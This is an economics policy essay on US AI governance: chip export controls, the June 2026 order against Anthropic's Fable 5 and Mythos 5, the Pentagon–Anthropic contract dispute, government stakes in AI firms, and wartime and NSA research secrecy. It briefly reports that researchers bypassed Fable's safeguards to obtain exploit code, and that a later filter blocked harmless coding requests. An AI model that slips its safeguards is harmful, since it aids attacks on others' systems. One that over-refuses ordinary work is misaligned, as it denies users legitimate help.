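The US has since extended its controls to chips that Chinese companies use without importing them. Tang (2026), in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI technology*, describes a November rule that requires overseas data centres serving companies in China, Russia, Iran and Cuba to identify their end users. Chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil face extra licensing requirements because the US considers the risk of diversion there higher than normal.

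The investment bank Jefferies estimated that the new rules could cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion the following year. Nvidia's acting chief executive, Colette Kress, said that overall revenue wouldn't suffer, because customers were already waiting for its newer chips. If she is right, Nvidia can sell the chips to other buyers, and the controls cost it little while the shortage lasts. The cost would rise once supply caught up with demand, or if customers in Southeast Asia switched to Chinese suppliers and stayed with them.

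### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Customs officers can inspect shipments of chips, but in June 2026 the Commerce Department applied export controls to two AI models that people were using over the internet, Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public on June 9, with safeguards meant to block dangerous requests. Mythos 5 was the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive cybersecurity.

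Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to block access to both models for all foreign nationals, anywhere in the world. Reuters reported that he warned in his letter that military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia could use the models (relayed in Kim (2026), *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse*). US export law can treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, and the order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

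The government did not publish the order or its legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) identifies a 2018 law as the most likely authority. That law lets the Commerce Department inform a company by private letter that it needs a licence for activities that may involve weapons of mass destruction. The department had used such letters fairly often to stop chip sales to particular Chinese buyers, but never to cut off every foreigner.

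A report by Amazon researchers prompted the order. They had got around Fable's safeguards and had it identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic repeated the tests and reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws, and that every model it tried could produce the same exploit. On that evidence, Chinese intelligence officers could get whatever the order withheld by using a domestic model.

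Anthropic was not a neutral judge, and the government had a better argument than those flaws suggest. As the Center for AI Safety pointed out, Anthropic itself considered the model too dangerous to release without safeguards. If users could easily bypass them, the public version might be too dangerous as well. The argument therefore depended largely on how much the bypass exposed. Anthropic said the bypass was narrow and exposed none of the abilities that made Mythos special. It also said government testers agreed that the safeguards were extremely strong.

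The Commerce Department lifted the controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored Fable the next day. By then, Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also blocked harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic promised government testers earlier access to its most capable models and computing power for their research. The US had also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. Kahn described the result as a de facto licensing regime, with officials apparently making up the rules as they went.

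The shutdown halted Gans's research. He had been using Fable to solve economic models, and going back to the previous generation didn't seem worth the effort if Fable might soon return. He noted that other countries responded by saying they needed their own AI, though he thought they would have imposed similar restrictions if their models had posed such risks. He agreed with his colleague Kevin Bryan that governments will have to regulate AI as they do dangerous biological agents, but he feared that checks on users would let governments watch what people do with it.

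A general-purpose technology has millions of users, many of whom build their own products and routines around it, whereas missile makers have a few customers and can vet each one before delivery. In Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's model, industries redesign their work only if they expect the improved technology to arrive, and the June order gave them reason to doubt that it would remain available. Kahn reported that potential customers, especially in Europe, had concluded that they needed a backup. The most capable open-source models were Chinese, so the order gave some companies a reason to consider Chinese AI, although it was meant to keep American AI away from China.

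Cowen has argued that the US should want foreigners to use American models because the models are a source of soft power, the ability to influence other countries by attraction rather than force. People who consult an American model every day may absorb some of the values and habits of thought its makers built into it. Sullivan and Feldman similarly warn that Chinese models could collect foreigners' data and spread propaganda. Nobody has measured how much a chatbot changes its users' political views, so the size of the benefit is a guess. The argument also supports selling access to models more than selling chips, because a foreign buyer can use American chips to run Chinese models. But access is easy to withdraw, and foreign customers saw in June how quickly that could happen.

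### When a government push works

Export controls slow a rival down, whereas industrial policy tries to speed up the country that pays for it. In Marginal Revolution's *The Sputnik vs. Deep Seek Moment*, Alex Tabarrok argues that the US response to DeepSeek was nearly the opposite of its response to Sputnik. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in 1957, the US spent more on research and on teaching science, mathematics and languages. It created ARPA, the defence research agency that later funded the forerunner of the internet. It also loosened immigration rules, attracted foreign scientists and continued to lower tariffs.

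Tabarrok considers several explanations. Some readers of his blog said that DeepSeek was unimpressive, but he was using it as a symbol of China's wider rise. Others said that Americans had feared the Soviet Union more. He replies that a greater fear of China would probably bring more tariffs and less immigration, since the people most worried about China already favour both. He accepts that an older electorate and tighter budgets explain a little. His own explanation is zero-sum thinking, the belief that one group can gain only at another's expense. Someone who thinks this way sees a foreign student as a competitor for a university place rather than as a future colleague.

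Two episodes cannot establish a cause, and these two differ less than he suggests. During the Sputnik years, the US and its allies also restricted exports of advanced technology to the Soviet bloc, so a country can control what it sells to a rival and still invest heavily at home. His comparison is more persuasive as a criticism of what current policy lacks. Restricting chips does nothing to train American engineers, and cutting research budgets or turning away foreign scientists makes it harder for industries to put AI to use.

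Operation Warp Speed, the US programme for Covid-19 vaccines, is Tabarrok's favourite example of a state push that worked. In 2020 he and several other economists urged governments to pay for vaccine factories before the trials ended, because a vaccine that arrived months earlier would be worth far more to society than its maker could charge. Warp Speed backed several vaccines at once and promised to buy doses in advance. It also had a clear target, and regulators could tell from clinical trials whether a company had met it.

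The economists' case for an early buyer applies to only part of AI. The companies that train leading models are not short of money. Meta alone was expected to spend about $145 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, so a subsidy for more data centres would mostly pay for things companies already plan to build. The private reward is much smaller for fixing flaws in free software that everyone relies on, or for testing whether an AI system helps patients in ordinary hospitals. A government could pay for results in these areas, as it did with vaccines. A contract for AGI would be much harder to write, because experts don't agree on what would count as delivery.

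The federal Genesis Mission, which Trump launched by executive order in November 2025, has some features of both approaches. The order likened its urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project, but the mission is mainly an effort to use AI in science. It directs the Department of Energy to connect the national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data to AI systems, and the department aims to double the productivity of American research within a decade. That fits the diffusion view well, because laboratories are an application sector and somebody has to pay for their redesign. But the goal is vague compared with Warp Speed's, which was a vaccine that protected people, because economists still disagree about how to measure research productivity. Faster supercomputers will also be of little use to scientists whose grants have been cut.

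## Secrecy, nationalization and government stakes in AI companies

Export controls and subsidies leave AI companies in private hands. Writers who compare AI to the atomic bomb often expect the government to go further and nationalize them, but people use that word for several different arrangements. Roughly in order of how much control they give the state, the government can:

- buy AI services on the terms that companies offer other customers
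- set conditions in its contracts, such as a right to use a model for any lawful purpose
- compel companies to accept its orders and put them first, under the Defense Production Act of 1950
- hold a minority of a company's shares
- own a company outright and choose its managers
- run a secret state project to build AI, as Aschenbrenner forecast

The ranking is approximate, because a small non-voting stake gives the government less control than an order under the Defense Production Act. An argument against one arrangement may have little force against another.

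### Cowen's case against nationalization

Tyler Cowen's column "How to Lose the AI Arms Race" (The Free Press, March 2026) opposes full state ownership of AI companies and a state-run AI project. Cowen argues that private firms built the best models, even in China, and that governments cannot match what those firms pay. He also thinks governments have a poor record with advanced software, according to TBPN Digest's summary of the column, *How to lose the AI arms race* (2026).

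The Chinese example shows that a country can build good models without owning the companies. But the Chinese government still decides case by case who may import Nvidia's chips, so the example isn't evidence that the state can leave the companies alone. Cowen's point about pay applies mainly to civil servants. Contractors run the US nuclear weapons laboratories and employ their staff, and a government-owned AI laboratory could be run the same way, though Congress would have to accept very high salaries.

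Cowen's point about software may also count against his own recommendation that the government buy AI from private firms. Private contractors built HealthCare.gov, the federal health-insurance website that barely worked when it opened in 2013. If the government is bad at managing software contractors, it may have the same trouble with AI companies.

In the closing passage, posted in Marginal Revolution's *The AI arms race* (2026), he writes that the biggest risk is that the government with the most powerful AI "becomes the bad guy itself". He cites the Vietnam War as the least controversial evidence that the US can do harm in the world. This objection is strongest against a secret project, because courts and voters cannot restrain what they don't know about. But a government that buys the best models also gains a lot of power.

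Cowen agrees only partly with each side. Like the security writers, he accepts that there is an arms race, and he wants capable military procurement so that private advances serve national security. He would combine this with faster technological progress, capitalism and some of the anti-war movement's suspicion of the US government, a mixture he admits is not entirely consistent. Better pay and better software do not protect models from theft, so he has not answered Aschenbrenner's argument about Chinese spies.

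### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Private ownership can restrain the government only if a company can refuse some of its demands, as Anthropic tried to do. Anthropic had signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). It loosened its usual terms for national-security work but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

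Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes its timeline from a court opinion. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On February 24 he met Anthropic's Dario Amodei and gave him three days to agree. Anthropic refused on February 26. Amodei said publicly that officials had threatened to label the company a supply-chain risk and to use the Defense Production Act to make it drop its limits. He called the threats contradictory because the first implied that Claude was dangerous and the second that it was essential.

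On March 3 Hegseth formally determined that Claude was a significant supply-chain risk in the Pentagon's systems, and three days later the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered Claude removed within 180 days. The designation also stopped defence contractors from using Claude for Pentagon work.

The Pentagon had relied on two legal powers, so Anthropic sued in two courts, with opposite results. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) reports that a federal judge in California ruled in August that the Pentagon had illegally punished the company for criticising its views on AI. On September 25 an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation, made under a 2018 law on the security of government purchases. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might change Claude's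 design to stop it from doing things the Pentagon believed its contract allowed. Anthropic disagreed and said it was considering further review.

The government coerced the company without taking shares in it or running it. Any customer may stop buying, but few can also tell other firms what to use, even for part of their work.

The military and Anthropic each had reason to fear what economists call hold-up, in which one party invests in a relationship and the other uses the resulting dependence to demand better terms. Military planners who build their routines around Claude depend on a company that can change it. A company that adapts its models for the military may find, as Anthropic did, that the customer wants new terms six months after signing. Firms that expect this will invest less in military products or charge more for them.

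The usual remedies are a second supplier and contracts that settle the important terms in advance. The Pentagon soon had a second supplier, because OpenAI reached its own agreement within days of Anthropic's refusal. That made compulsion harder to justify, but it also meant that Anthropic's refusal restrained the government less. The Pentagon mostly treated Anthropic as an unreliable supplier that it could replace, whereas Thompson had imagined a state crushing a rival power.

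### Shares for the public

Proposals for government stakes are mainly about who gets the profits. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a 50% tax on AI companies, payable in stock. President Trump has shown interest in government stakes, and OpenAI has offered equity of its own. In August 2025 the government agreed to take about 10% of the chipmaker Intel in exchange for grants, most of which it had already awarded. It took no seat on the board and agreed to vote with the board on most matters.

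A company can pay a tax in stock without spending cash. If it has 100 shares and issues 100 new ones to a public fund, the fund owns half the company, and each existing shareholder's stake is worth about half as much as before. The federal corporate tax already takes 21% of taxable profit. If the company paid out all its after-tax profit, the fund would receive half of the remaining 79%, bringing the public's total share to 60.5%.

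The best fiscal argument for shares is that they gain value before a company makes a profit. An AI company may spend everything it earns on data centres and owe little tax for years while its owners become very rich. Shares would also give the federal government some insurance against losing tax revenue. Most of that revenue comes from taxes on individual incomes and payrolls, so if AI shifted income from workers to the owners of AI companies, a public stake would gain value as other revenue fell. A fund could pay the proceeds to citizens, as Alaska does with some of its oil wealth.

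Economists can object to any large stake, with or without votes, because the state would be both owner and regulator. Suppose a safety agency wants to delay a model, and the delay would cost the company $10 billion in profit. A government that only taxes the company would lose $2.1 billion, while one that also owns half the shares would lose $6.05 billion. The officials who set the agency's budget might care about that loss even if the agency ignored it.

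The risk that politicians will direct a company's investment is greater when the government owns the company outright or holds a voting stake. A president could press the company to build data centres in swing states, or to drop a research programme that embarrasses the government. A passive stake like the one in Intel reduces this risk, although the Anthropic dispute shows that officials can pressure a company without owning any of it.

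Even minority government stakes can weaken competition. A government that owns part of OpenAI but none of its rivals has a reason to favour OpenAI in contracts and licences. If it owns half of every leading company, it gains little when one of them wins customers from another by cutting prices. A fund that needs dividends would also benefit from high prices, which slow adoption in the application sectors. Government stakes alone would therefore not fix the spillover problem in Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's model.

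OpenAI's offer deserves some suspicion for the same reasons. A company that gives the government shares gains a shareholder that also regulates it and buys its products. A compulsory one-off tax on all AI companies would at least not favour the one that volunteered, but investors would not know whether Congress would repeat it. Although the tax could not discourage investment already made, companies that expected another might build fewer data centres.

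Other supporters of public ownership include Reuven Avi-Yonah, a tax law professor, and the technologists Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders. Schneier and Sanders have called for "public AI", models that public institutions build and run as an alternative to commercial ones. The state would own a model without taking over a company, and private firms would still compete with it. Swiss universities released such a model, Apertus, in 2025. It was well behind the best commercial models, which supports Cowen's doubts about a state's ability to lead the field, but a public model can still be useful to a school or a court.

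### What wartime secrecy cost

A secret state project would hide its results, and the government can also order private inventors to hide theirs. The economic objection is that inventors build on one another's work, so hiding a result leads to fewer later inventions. The loss could be large for a general-purpose technology, which depends on its users' inventions.

Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, tests the objection with evidence from the Second World War. From July 1940, the US Patent Office could order an applicant to keep an invention secret for as long as national security required. Anyone who disobeyed could lose the patent and, from 1941, spend up to two years in prison. There was no appeal. The office issued about 11,200 orders, covering roughly one in 25 patent applications filed during the war, and in November 1945 it lifted most of those still in force.

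Gross first looked at the effect on firms. He measured the share of each firm's wartime patent applications in a field that the office had made secret, then compared the firm's patenting in that field before and after the war. An increase in that share from near zero to 100% reduced the chance that a firm patented in the field at all in 1946–50 by about 27 percentage points. The reduction was about 40 points for firms without government research contracts, and he found no significant effect for contractors.

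Gross then examined how secrecy affected later inventions. Secret patents were more important than average, so comparing them directly with other patents would mislead. He relied instead on the fact that most secrecy orders ended at the same time. An application from 1940 could stay secret for five years, while one from 1945 stayed secret for only a few months. Among patents from non-contractors, he compared secret ones with others of the same type and year, and estimated that the secret ones filed in 1945 were nearly 15% more likely to receive a later citation than those filed in 1940. The difference came mostly from inventions filed three or four years afterwards and then faded. Gross describes this as a missing generation of follow-on invention, but because the difference faded, secrecy seems to have delayed progress rather than permanently suppressed the ideas.

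Secrecy also appears to have kept products off the market. Gross searched the catalogues of Du Pont, the largest American chemical company, for new chemical terms from wartime patents. Terms from secret patents were almost entirely missing from the 1944 and 1946 catalogues, but by 1949 they were no rarer than terms from other patents.

The secrecy orders kept inventions out of public view, as the government wanted. Technical words that first appeared in secret patents became much more common in books and other patents only after the orders ended. This is weaker evidence that the orders kept inventions from spies. Soviet agents obtained the design of the atomic bomb from inside the Manhattan Project, which guarded its work far more closely than the Patent Office did. Gross left that project's patents out of his analysis, so his results don't cover the case that security writers care about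 most. He also notes that the fields with the most secrecy orders grew quickly both before and after the war, which suggests that the total damage may have been limited.

The same war provides the best evidence for a large government research effort. The Office of Scientific Research and Development paid firms and universities to work on radar and other military technologies. *America, Jump-started* (Gross and Sampat, 2023) found that this spending created clusters of technology companies across the US and raised high-tech entrepreneurship and employment, with effects lasting until at least the 1970s.

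Much of that research was secret too, but this can be reconciled with Gross's results. Unlike firms outside the programme, contractors had a paying customer and could ask permission to share an invention with other military suppliers. After the war, most of the results became public and anyone could build on them. Gross and Sampat's evidence therefore supports government funding of research through contracts, but gives little support to state ownership or to a secret AI project with no end date.

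### The pause in cryptography research

Cryptography was among the fields that wartime secrecy affected most. Gross found that the Patent Office made 45% of cryptography patent applications secret between 1939 and 1945. In 2026 the government again tried to restrict research in the field.

Anthropic (2026) said in a joint statement with OpenAI on December 5 that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They had reported the weaknesses to the government. Three days earlier, the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US, had publicly urged a faster move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. The weaknesses do not affect the federal standards for post-quantum cryptography.

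The New York Times then reported that the NSA had asked both companies to pause such research. According to *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, Google had agreed as well. Anonymous sources said that Anthropic's work had been on hold since October and that Google's had almost stopped in November. They also said the NSA was considering security clearances for sensitive cryptography work in the AI industry and a right to see important findings first. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements. In the 1990s the government tried to control the use and export of strong encryption and eventually failed.

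The NSA's request involved no shares and, as far as the reports show, no legal compulsion. It still went further in one respect than the wartime orders, which kept existing inventions secret but did not tell people to stop inventing. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the government was right to decide how companies do this work and who sees the results.

The companies did not mention a pause in their joint statement. They said they had restricted access to the findings, would not publish their methods and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks. They defended the research itself, arguing that finding a weakness early gives defenders time to act.

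*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) calls for care in disclosing flaws in systems that people already use, but opposes slowing discovery. People trust a code because many experts have tried and failed to break it. Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT mathematician who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, also doubts that mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a handful of laboratories. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, though her distinction between disclosure and discovery doesn't depend on that.

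Gross's results mostly support her distinction. Temporary secrecy about a flaw has a natural end, when users have replaced the weak code. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to replace it in their own systems in the first half of 2027. A pause in research has no such end, and it leaves defenders unaware of flaws that somebody else may find. Clearances could also recreate the wartime division between contractors and everyone else, shutting out university cryptographers and small firms.

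Those who favor secrecy on security grounds reply that rivals can copy a discovery much faster than they can make it. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that the companies had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power, and that some intelligence officials feared China would steal the work. If the method were published, a rival would not have to search for it. Even if China eventually found the same flaws, a six-month delay would be valuable if banks and government agencies used it to change their encryption.

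That is a good reason not to publish, but a weaker reason to stop the research. Someone who stole a model could use it to find the flaws again even if nobody had written them down, so hiding the results achieves little unless the companies also protect their model weights. They can do that while their researchers keep looking for flaws.

VandeHei also reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more closely than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. He compares this to a secret regulatory regime, although he approves of how officials handled the cryptography findings. He thinks the NSA's role almost certainly influenced Trump's choice of Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead the "Super Intelligence Force", an AI task force that Trump announced in October 2026. VandeHei describes the government testing private companies'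 models and sometimes holding them back, rather than running a state project, as the task force's name suggests.

Secret decisions of this kind cause harm even if each one is sensible. Businesses cannot plan around rules they haven't seen, and outsiders cannot tell whether officials blocked a model because it was dangerous or because its maker had annoyed them. Anthropic could at least challenge the Pentagon's designation in court, where judges examined the department's reasons in public.
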